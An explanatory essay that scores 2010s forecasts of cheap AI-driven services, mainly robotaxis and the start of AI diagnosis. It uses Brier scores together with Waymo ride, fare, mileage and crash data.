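# How the 2010s forecasts of AI-driven abundance turned out

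## The forecasts and the rules for scoring them

In the mid-2010s some entrepreneurs, researchers and analysts forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots would soon make everyday services cheap or nearly free. Cars would drive themselves, software would diagnose disease, robots would operate on patients, and computer tutors would match the best human teachers. They expected prices to fall because a machine's labour would cost little more than its electricity. They had some reason for optimism. From about 2012 deep learning, the training of large networks of simple computing units on many examples, had brought sudden gains in recognising images and speech, and companies were spending heavily to apply it in cars and hospitals.

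Peter Diamandis, the American entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE competitions for inventors, gave the fullest statement of the forecast in July 2016. Many people at the time worried that AI would destroy jobs and incomes. In an essay on the cost of living, Diamandis replied that they were overlooking how much cheaper the things people buy were about to become.

### Demonetization

Diamandis calls the mechanism *demonetization*, by which he means that technology makes an expensive product or service much cheaper, or free. (Economists use the word for something unrelated, the withdrawal of a currency.) The standard examples are cameras, encyclopedias and phone calls. A family that wanted photographs once paid for a camera, film and developing, and now a phone takes the pictures at no extra charge. Free reference sites replaced printed encyclopedias, and internet calling largely eliminated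 long-distance charges.

In these cases, people had mostly been paying for a way to store or move information, and a device they already owned took over that job. They still pay for the phone and the data plan, so "free" means free at the moment of use. The same can happen to taxi rides and operations only if skilled human labour makes up most of the price and software can supply that skill for next to nothing, because a phone cannot replace the vehicles, operating rooms and land.

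Diamandis applied it anyway to transport, medicine, education and housing. He predicted that summoning a driverless car would be "5 to 10 times cheaper" than owning a car. AI would diagnose disease for the cost of electricity, and the best surgeons would be robots. The best professors would be AIs, whose lessons would be effectively free for rich and poor children alike. Housing would become cheap because people who could read or sleep on the way to work would accept long commutes and live where land costs little, while robots and 3D printers cut the cost of building.

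Diamandis predicted all this would happen over "the next decade or two". Counted from July 2016, that puts the deadline between July 2026 and July 2036. As of December 2026, the earlier date has passed and the later one is more than nine years away. Anything on the list that has already happened counts as a success, but it is fair to call the rest a failure only if we hold Diamandis to one decade.

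Other people forecast nearer dates, which have already passed. Fortune (September 2017) reported that Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, put "sleeping in our cars" two years away, so the forecast came due in September 2019. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, expected self-driving cars to arrive within a decade and thought they could end car ownership, according to the World Economic Forum's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* (2016). That decade ended in June 2026. Relying on forecasts that are already due skews the sample toward the most impatient forecasters, because someone who promises a thing in two years takes a bigger risk than someone who allows twenty.

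### Capability, deployment and price

"The best surgeons will be robots" sounds like one forecast and contains several, which can come apart. A *capability claim* is a forecast that a machine will be able to do a task at a stated standard. A *deployment claim* is a forecast that the machine will be in ordinary use at a stated scale. A *price claim* is a forecast that users will pay less as a result. Applied to the five fields of Diamandis's essay, the split looks like this:

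| Field | Capability | Deployment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | A car drives on public roads with nobody at the wheel | Robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board) replace many private cars | Getting around costs a fifth to a tenth of what owning a car costs |
| Diagnosis | Software diagnoses at least as accurately as good doctors | Clinics rely on it routinely | A diagnosis costs about as much as the electricity |
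| Surgery | A robot operates better than the best human surgeons | Hospitals let robots perform ordinary operations | Patients and insurers pay much less |
| Teaching | An AI teaches as well as the best professors | Pupils of every income learn from one | Lessons are effectively free |
| Housing | Machines build homes with far less labour, and self-driving cars make long commutes painless | Builders and commuters adopt both widely | Households pay much less for a home |

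Diamandis stated most of the capability and price claims outright. The deployment claims are mostly implied by the price claims, since a price cannot fall for millions of people until millions use the machine.

Splitting a forecast into its separate claims shows how confident someone must be in each for the whole to be likely. Suppose someone in 2016 gave a capability an 80% chance of arriving on time, wide use an 80% chance of following if it did, and lower prices an 80% chance of following from wide use. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so someone fairly sure of each step should still give cheap rides only about even odds. In conversation, people rarely multiply the probabilities and instead imagine the machine working and assume low prices will follow.

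The split also determines what evidence counts. A laboratory test can show whether a robot is able to stitch tissue, but only hospital records can show whether surgeons let it do so. A clinical trial can show that software reads scans well without showing what a scan costs. Price claims need an extra check because prices move for many reasons. A fall in rents during a recession would not show that Diamandis was right about housing. If rents rose because interest rates or planning rules changed, cheaper building methods might still have kept them lower than they would otherwise have been. The definition therefore includes the words "as a result".

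Each claim then receives one of four verdicts.

- *Met*: the thing happened at the stated standard or scale by the stated date.
- *Partly met*: it happened by that date in a narrower form, for instance in a few cities, for a single disease, or with a much smaller price cut.
- *Missed*: the date passed without it. A machine that arrives three years late still leaves the forecast missed, though the delay deserves a note, since a three-year slip is a different mistake from expecting something that never comes.
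- *Not yet due*: the thing has not happened, and the horizon, meaning the time the forecast allows, has not run out.

"Partly met" gives a judge the most room to be generous or harsh, usually because the forecaster left a quantity undefined. Steve Ballmer's remark about the iPhone is the standard example. Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, said in 2007 that Apple's phone would not get "any significant market share", and the remark now appears on many lists of the worst technology predictions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and the journalist Dan Gardner analysed it in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). According to Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of their argument, the iPhone held 42% of the American smartphone market but only 6% of the world market for mobile phones of all kinds. The forecast looks absurd against the first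 figure and defensible against the second. It is sensible for a judge to use the market, place or standard that the forecaster named and, if there is none, to say which one the judge picked.

### Which forecasts count

A forecast qualifies for scoring if it was made in public between 2012 and 2018 and an outsider can check it. The original wording must survive, because people's recollections of old predictions drift toward whatever makes the better story. The period begins with the first wave of enthusiasm for deep learning and ends early enough to leave at least eight years of outcomes to examine. A checkable forecast names something an outsider could observe and gives a date or at least a window. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his forecasts easy to score. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates as late as 2050 (Brooks 2022,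 *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*).

Most forecasts from that decade were harder to score, a problem older than AI. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to measure how accurate past forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts. He could learn little from the old ones because their wording was often too loose to judge, the facts needed to judge them were sometimes hard to find, and forecasters seldom stated how confident they were. There was also usually no baseline, meaning a simple rival method to compare them with.

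Nobody kept a register of every AI forecast of the 2010s. The ones people still quote, such as Ballmer's, are famous largely because they failed, while people forget the ones that came true because what they predicted is now ordinary. A tally of well-known forecasts will therefore overstate how often forecasters were wrong, however careful the scoring.

Insisting on checkable forecasts biases the sample in the same direction. A commentator who said that AI "may" transform medicine cannot be proved wrong. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, published by Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, repeats his joke that a person can confidently predict that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow and not be wrong when they don't. The rule therefore leaves out vague forecasters and keeps those who gave a number. The sample also includes few sceptics, because newspapers rarely reported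 that someone expected taxis to keep their drivers. A tally of this sample can show how particular prominent forecasts fared, and something about why, but it cannot give a hit rate for forecasters in general.

### The Brier score

A verdict records whether a claim came true and ignores how sure the forecaster was. Somebody who gave robot surgeons a 30% chance and somebody who called them a certainty would get the same "missed". The usual remedy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a measure that now bears the name of its inventor, Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster stated and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

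Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p the stated probability and o the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

An enthusiast gives each of five claims a 90% chance, and one comes true. The gap is 0.1 on the claim that came true and 0.9 on each of the other four, so the score is (0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.65. A sceptic who gives each claim a 10% chance scores (0.81 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.17. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and always says 50% has a gap of 0.5 on every claim. Each squared gap is 0.25, so that person scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is far better than the enthusiast's 0.65.

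The sceptic's 0.17 is close to the best score available to anyone who gives all five claims the same probability. Brier showed that the best constant forecast equals the share of events that occur, here 20%, which scores 0.16. To do better, a forecaster has to put a high probability on the claim that will come true and lower ones on the rest. Brier illustrated the gain with ten rain forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which tended to be high on the wet occasions and low on the dry ones, scored about 0.10. On Brier's original scale these scores are 0.42 and 0.19, because he added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", giving a range of 0 to 2.

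The same conversion helps with scores from forecasting tournaments, in which large numbers of people put probabilities on questions about world affairs. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* compares an average performance in one such tournament to that of a person who states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, which earns 0.32 on the old scale and 0.16 on the modern one. Someone who is right 93% of the time at 93% confidence scores 0.132, or 0.066 after halving, which is close to the scores of the best individuals. The tournament questions mostly resolved within months, so we shouldn't expect forecasts that look ten years ahead to score as well.

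Both of these imaginary people have perfect *calibration*: their stated confidence matches how often their forecasts come true. Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed, and a little algebra shows that this one succeeds. If a person believes that an event has probability p but announces q, the score that person should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

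The forecaster's announcement doesn't affect the term p(1 − p), and the term (q − p)² is zero only when the forecaster announces the probability they believe. A person who believes robotaxis have a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 for announcing 60% and 0.40 for announcing 100%. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself".

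With only five claims, a single outcome can change the scores a lot. If a second claim had come true, the enthusiast's score would have fallen from 0.65 to 0.49 and the sceptic's would have risen from 0.17 to 0.33. A "partly met" claim creates the same gap, because the formula accepts only 1 or 0, so it is fair to compute the score both ways and report both results. Diamandis's five fields are also not independent tests. The forecasts share an assumption about how fast AI would improve and how readily it would turn into cheap services, and an error there would damage all of them at once.

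### What "soon" leaves out

Diamandis attached no percentages to these claims, so the 90% in the example is an assumption about how much confidence a plain "will" conveys.

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, described how American intelligence officers learned this. In March 1951 his office warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In the five-claim example, with the same outcomes, reading the phrase as 20% gives a score of 0.16, and reading it as 80% gives 0.52. The first score equals that of the best constant forecast, and the second is about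 twice as bad as the score for always saying 50%.

In 1961 President Kennedy's military advisers gave the planned invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success, a phrase whose writer reportedly meant 25%. Decades later, the company Good Judgment asked people at one of its workshops to turn the phrase into a number. Their answers had a similar spread, from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

Kent tried to fix the meanings of such words by assigning them probabilities. He put "probable", with "likely" as a synonym, at 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" at 93%, give or take 6. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which binds American intelligence agencies today, places "likely" between 55% and 80%. If a forecaster called five claims likely and one was true, the five would score 0.46 at Kent's central figure and 0.28 at the bottom of the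 modern range. Neither scale governed what entrepreneurs wrote on their blogs, so someone scoring their forecasts has to choose which probabilities to use.

A forecast that says "soon" also leaves the date unclear. Tetlock and Gardner, in a passage that Econlib (2015) reprinted, observed that "a forecast without a time frame is absurd" and that people make such forecasts anyway, usually without meaning to deceive. When the forecast is made, speaker and audience share a rough idea of the period it covers, so nobody notices that the date is missing. Years later they have lost that shared idea, and each side can remember whichever period suits it.

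The period that "soon" covers also depends on what is supposed to happen. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey in which 600 native English speakers judged when words such as "just" and "recently" fit events from brushing one's teeth to getting married. A person can say "I just brushed my teeth" some minutes afterwards, and "I just celebrated my birthday" some days afterwards. The researchers attributed the difference to how long the event lasts and how often it recurs. They studied words about the past, so the result applies to "soon" only by analogy. If the analogy holds, "soon" is hard to interpret in forecasts of new technology, because an event that has never happened, such as a robot outperforming the best surgeon, has no usual interval to guide the listener.

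Suppose somebody in 2016 was 90% sure that robots would "soon" be the best surgeons, and that in 2026 they are not. If "soon" meant five years, the forecast has failed and adds 0.81 to the sum of squared errors. If it meant twenty, the forecast is not yet due and adds nothing. The score depends partly on the judge's guess about what "soon" meant, so the judge should state that guess and check whether a different one changes the verdict. Diamandis's "decade or two" could mean ten years or twenty, but it ends by July 2036 at the latest. After that, a judge will have to guess only how confident he was.

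## Autonomous vehicles, scored by rides, miles and fares

Many forecasters predicted dates for self-driving cars, and most of those dates have passed. The evidence for judging these forecasts is unusually good because California requires robotaxi companies to report their rides and miles to a state regulator every quarter. Outsiders can use these reports to check the largest American service without relying on its press releases.

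### The dated forecasts

Elon Musk's remark about "sleeping in our cars" was one of several such forecasts. In December 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla would reach "complete autonomy" in about two years. In April 2019 he told investors that a software update would turn cars Tesla had already sold into taxis, putting "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year. The tally covers 2012–2018, so it excludes the 2019 forecast. Musk had an obvious interest in making these forecasts. From October 2016 Tesla charged buyers thousands of dollars for an option called Full Self-Driving, which could not yet drive the car.

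In a September 2016 essay, John Zimmer, co-founder and then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, forecast that self-driving fleets would provide the majority of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. Lyft would have profited from both changes. General Motors had invested $500 million in Lyft that January, and the two companies were planning a self-driving fleet together.

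Carmakers mostly set 2020 or 2021 as their target for self-driving cars. Nissan said in 2013 that it would sell several self-driving models by 2020. In the summer of 2016, BMW set 2021 as the year for a fully automated car. Ford promised a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car for ride-hailing in 2021, with no steering wheel or pedals.

The boldest forecast came in May 2017 from RethinkX, a think tank founded by the technology investor James Arbib and the entrepreneur Tony Seba. It predicted that by 2030 fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of the miles Americans travel by road, at a quarter to a tenth of the cost per mile of buying a new car. Besides saving the driver's wage, it argued, a fleet could run its cars almost continuously and spread their purchase price over many more miles than a private owner, whose car is parked most of the day.

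Todd Litman, of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has published and regularly revised a much slower forecast since 2013. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) expects it to take until at least 2045 for half of new vehicles to be autonomous, and until 2060 for half of all vehicles on the road. He thinks optimists reasoned too readily from digital cameras, smartphones and personal computers, the same kind of example Diamandis used. Cars cost more and last longer than those products, and governments regulate them more strictly because a failure can kill. He also points out that most of the optimists had money at stake.

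Slow fleet turnover alone delays adoption. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year and keep about 290 million on the road, so even if every new one drove itself from tomorrow, replacing half the fleet would take about nine years. RethinkX expected most households to stop owning cars, so existing cars would not need to be replaced one for one. RethinkX and Litman therefore differ mainly on whether people will give up their own cars. Litman deserves less credit for his current dates than if he had fixed them in 2013, because each new edition draws on more evidence. Rodney Brooks, who publicly scores his own dated predictions, also expected slower adoption.

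### Missed dates and one large survivor

The carmakers missed their dates. Nissan and BMW kept selling driver-assistance systems, and Ford closed Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed, in October 2022. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020. Lyft sold its own in April 2021, five months before the end of Zimmer's five-year forecast.

General Motors got further than the other carmakers. Its subsidiary Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On October 2 of that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Our World in Data, which adds up the state's robotaxi filings, counts only Waymo's trips after that. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024,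 after spending more than $10 billion.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and started full-time paid service in San Francisco in August 2023. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 rides a week. By November it was giving more than half a million a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

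Sources disagree slightly about how many places Waymo serves. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas in November, and Hong gave 15 cities. The count depends partly on whether San José is treated as separate from San Francisco. Waymo is behind its own plan on any of these counts. It said in February that new money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, but it had added about nine by the end of October.

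Waymo does not publish a full account of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cited Bloomberg city figures that add up to at least 3,800 cars, including more than 1,200 around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Herger then scaled up a figure of 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area to about 4 million nationwide. That is probably too high. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported 1.53 million rides in all of California in September, the busiest month so far, and Los Angeles must have supplied a good part of them. If the 1.4 million was a statewide figure, Herger's method gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or a little under 600,000 a week, which fits Waymo's own statement.

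Tesla was supposed to have a million robotaxis in 2020. It started carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and Musk said in January 2026 that some cars there had begun running without the employee. In California, Tesla's ride service operates under the type of permit limousine companies hold. A state official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Amazon's Zoox runs driverless cars in San Francisco, but its rides there are free.

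Waymo's closest rival in size is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu reported that the service gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, not far behind Waymo's pace that year.

### Off the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. Diamandis's housing forecast relied on long commutes, and most long American commutes use freeways.

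Waymo has since stopped its freeway rides twice. After its cars entered construction zones in May 2026, it paused freeway rides across the country and restored them gradually from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another moved to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, though it still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The company said there were no injuries or collisions. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department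 that it has fixed the problem.

These stoppages are directly relevant to Musk's forecast of "complete autonomy". Engineers grade driving automation in levels. A level 4 car drives itself under limited conditions, and a level 5 car drives itself under all normal conditions. Waymo's cars operate at level 4 in areas the company has mapped in advance, which exclude freeways as of December 2026. Litman argues that most of the benefits people hoped for require level 5.

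### Empty miles and remote help

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's passenger services, requires robotaxi companies to report separately the miles their cars drive while waiting for a request, heading to a pickup, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up Waymo's filings from August 2023 to December 2025. Over 13.8 million trips and 86 million miles, the cars had a passenger aboard for about 54% of the distance. That share started at 36% and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. Earlier research found that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger.

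In the third quarter of 2026, the share of miles that Waymo's cars drove without a rider rose to 47.9%, from 41.1% in the second quarter. Hubbard reported 4.08 million rides in California, 3% fewer than in the second quarter, while the cars drove 33.3 million miles, 18% more. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than demand grew, sent cars to prepare new areas, and was still recovering from the freeway pause. The filings don't show how much each of these contributed. If the first was the main cause, the share will fall again when demand catches up.

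The filings also record remote assistance, or help from a person outside the car over the network. Waymo logged 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the quarter, about 4 per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that because of this help, Waymo's service "is not autonomous driving". In a filing about a power cut, Waymo said that a stopped car did not necessarily need the help its staff gave.

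If each stop takes a worker five minutes, which may well be an overestimate, remote assistance took about 13,500 hours of work in the quarter. Human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would have needed over 2 million hours to cover the same distance. By this rough measure, remote assistance takes less than 1% of the labour that driving took, so the software has replaced most of the driver's work. The estimate leaves out cleaners, mechanics and roadside crews, and the cost of keeping enough staff ready for a surge in requests. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked streets.

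### Waymo's share of American driving

Waymo's driverless cars cover a tiny share of the miles Americans drive. They had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 271 million by June 2026, according to Waymo, an increase of about 175 million in a year. With an earlier set of safety figures, Waymo reported a more recent pace of over 4 million miles a week, or just over 200 million a year. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022.

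200 million / 3.2 trillion ≈ 0.00006, or 0.006%

Waymo therefore drives about one of every 16,000 miles driven in the United States. The share is somewhat higher today because the fleet has grown, but even doubling it would barely change the conclusion.

RethinkX forecast a share of the miles that people travel, so the half of its mileage that Waymo drives without passengers should not count. Without those miles, the share is about one mile in 30,000, assuming that robotaxis carry roughly as many people per trip as private cars do. Reaching 95% from there would take almost fifteen doublings. Waymo's mileage in California nearly doubled in the past year. If the whole industry doubled its mileage every year, it would reach 95% in about 2041. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would require a doubling roughly every three months.

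Building enough cars would be another obstacle. The roughly 2,100 robotaxis in California drove 33.3 million miles in a quarter, or about 16,000 each, a rate of more than 60,000 a year. RethinkX was right that fleet cars would be driven much more than private ones, which typically cover well under 15,000 miles a year. But the robotaxis had passengers aboard for only 52% of the distance, so it would still take about 90 million of them to carry 95% of the nation's mileage. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, and 90 million is nearly six years of all American vehicle sales.

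Zimmer's forecasts missed by similar margins. He expected robotaxis to provide most Lyft rides by 2021. Lyft gave more than 800 million rides in 2024, and all of Waymo's rides in 2025 would make up less than 2% of that number. He also forecast the end of car ownership, but roughly nine in ten American households still have a car, and the share is about the same in Los Angeles, where Waymo has its second-largest fleet.

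### Fares against the cost of owning a car

Testing Diamandis's "5 to 10 times cheaper" requires a fare and an ownership cost, both per mile.

Obi, a company whose app compares ride-hailing prices, has published two surveys of fares in the San Francisco area. In the spring of 2025 the average Waymo ride cost $20.43, against $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Around the end of that year Waymo's average had fallen to $19.69, while Uber's had risen to $17.47 and Lyft's to $15.47. Waymo's premium over Uber had shrunk from 31% to 13%, in the direction the forecasters expected, but the driverless ride was still more expensive.

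The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, estimates what it costs to own and run a new car, including depreciation, insurance, finance and fuel. Its 2025 figure was $11,577 a year for someone who drives 15,000 miles, or 77 cents a mile. Diamandis's forecast therefore implies a robotaxi fare of between 8 and 15 cents a mile. Waymo's passengers in California travelled an average of 4.25 miles per ride in the third quarter of 2026, which gives:

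$19.69 / 4.25 miles ≈ $4.63 a mile

That is about six times as expensive as owning the car. The figure is approximate because it combines a San Francisco fare from late 2025 with a statewide distance from 2026. But trips were shorter when Obi collected the fares, and using the shorter distance would make the fare per mile higher. For the forecast to be right, the estimated price would have to be too high by a factor of thirty or more.

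Someone in San Francisco who would otherwise buy a new car and make only a few short trips a week could still save money with Waymo. The AAA's $11,577 a year would pay for about 590 rides at Obi's average fare, or 11 a week. The same person could save more with Uber, at least at the fares in Obi's surveys, so the saving doesn't come from automation. It would also be smaller for someone willing to buy a used car.

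The price stays high partly because a Waymo car currently drives 1.9 miles for each mile that a passenger pays for. To break even at 8 to 15 cents a paid mile, the company would have to keep its total costs to 4 to 8 cents for each mile driven. Electricity alone costs about 5 cents a mile at household prices, which leaves at most 3 cents for the car, its sensors, cleaning, insurance, repairs and remote staff. Diamandis's upper figure of ten times cheaper would therefore be out of reach even if the car cost nothing.

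A company can set its fares well above or below its costs. Waymo may charge more than it needs to because it has few cars and no driverless competitor in San Francisco that charges for rides. But Alphabet's accounts suggest that its fares may be below its costs. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet does not report Waymo separately, and much of the spending must go on engineering and entering new cities, so outsiders cannot work out the cost of a ride from these numbers. Investors are evidently still paying for the expansion, as Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

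Tesla's rides were the cheapest in Obi's second survey, averaging $8.17. Its cars in the San Francisco area had a person behind the wheel, so the price was low because Tesla chose to charge little. Litman expects self-driving taxis to end up cheaper than Uber and human-driven taxis but more expensive per mile than owning a car. Fares so far are consistent with the comparison to car ownership.

### Crashes, and who counted them

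RethinkX also expected large gains in safety, and Tesla said in October 2016 that the hardware in its new cars could support driving at a level of safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver". The evidence on safety is much more favourable, but it comes from Waymo's cars, which carry a different set of sensors from Tesla's.

Waymo published its latest comparison in September 2026. It covers the 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, whoever was at fault in the crashes. The company compares its rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

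| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's own staff produced the comparison, but anyone can download the data and repeat the work. They counted Waymo's crashes from reports that federal rules require. They took the human rates from police reports and weighted them toward the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury comparison has no such adjustment. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over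 the same distance, and Waymo had about 3, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Peer-reviewed journals have published the methods.

Other objections are harder to answer. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder comparison. Waymo has not yet adjusted for the time of day, and none of its five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven two years ago are weaker evidence about today's cars. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate we would expect only three or four deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a firm conclusion about fatal crashes.

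The human rates also exclude freeways. The 95% figure describes driving on city streets, so it does not contradict California's decision to ban the cars from freeways. On the roads it covers, California's own count shows the same direction of change as Waymo's figures. Waymo reported 201 collisions to the state in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291, even though its cars drove more. That is 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record, and it includes even the slightest contact.

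### Verdicts

The tally below applies the earlier rules to the forecasts that outsiders can check. Travis Kalanick's forecast counts only for the arrival of self-driving cars, because he said they could end car ownership, not that they would.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamandis: cars drive with nobody at the wheel | July 2036 | Met | Public rides near Phoenix since October 2020 |
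| Diamandis: robotaxis replace many private cars | July 2036 | Not yet due | About 0.006% of US vehicle miles |
| Diamandis: rides cost a fifth to a tenth of owning a car | July 2036 | Not yet due | Fares about six times the cost of owning |
| Musk: "complete autonomy" | December 2017 | Missed | Tesla still developing it |
| Musk: "sleeping in our cars" | September 2019 | Missed | Possible as a Waymo passenger, in some cities |
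| Zimmer: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | September 2021 | Missed | Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| Zimmer: car ownership all but over in big cities | 2025 | Missed | Most households still own cars |
| Nissan: several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Missed | Driver assistance only |
| BMW: fully automated car | 2021 | Missed | Driver assistance, with narrow exceptions |
| Ford: high-volume car with no steering wheel | 2021 | Missed | Ford closed Argo AI in 2022 |
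| Kalanick: self-driving cars arrive | June 2026 | Partly met | Taxis in about 15 American cities |
| RethinkX: 95% of miles in robotaxi fleets | 2030 | Not yet due | Needs a doubling about every three months |
| RethinkX: much safer travel | 2030 | Partly met | Large gains on city streets, by Waymo's count |
| Litman: half of new vehicles autonomous | 2045 at the earliest | Not yet due | Far below half |

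Suppose each plain "will" meant 90% confidence. The nine forecasts that have either come true or reached their dates then have a Brier score of 0.63 if Kalanick's counts as a success and 0.72 if it counts as a failure. Leaving out RethinkX's safety claim, which is half fulfilled and still open, makes little difference. Always saying 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, so these forecasters were badly overconfident about dates.

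Musk's 2019 promise, outside the tally, missed by the widest margin. A million robotaxis would be more than 250 times Waymo's current American fleet.

Ride and mileage records are good for checking claims about deployment but much less useful for explaining why it went as it did. They don't show whether Waymo could have expanded faster under looser rules, or whether stricter rules would have prevented the freeway incidents. They also don't show whether Waymo could charge less and stay solvent, because Alphabet reports its results together with those of other businesses. The biggest gap is in the evidence on car ownership. California's filings count trips but don't record whether the passenger would otherwise have driven, called an Uber, taken a bus or stayed at home, so even a tenfold rise in rides would not show how many households had given up a car.

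## AI diagnosis, scored by clinical trials and workforce figures

California requires robotaxi companies to report every mile, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the diagnoses that software makes. Scoring the medical forecasts therefore requires clinical trials and workforce figures. The trials can show whether software finds disease as well as doctors do, and the workforce figures show whether hospitals need fewer doctors. In radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays and other scans, the two seem to conflict. AI now matches specialists at finding some diseases, while American hospitals are struggling to hire enough radiologists.

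### Hinton, Khosla and the cancer claim

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, made the most famous of these forecasts. He was speaking in 2016 at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Most retellings stop there, but the transcript in *Is the singularity near* continues, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already," which extends the deadline from 2021 to 2026.

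Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had gone further four years earlier. In a January 2012 Khosla Ventures essay, *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, he expected that within 10 to 15 years his phone would give him a medical opinion "far more accurate" than the average doctor's, provided that investment continued and the American Medical Association did not block it. He also called a world mostly without doctors, or at least without average ones, "more likely than not", a more explicit estimate of likelihood than most forecasters of the time gave.

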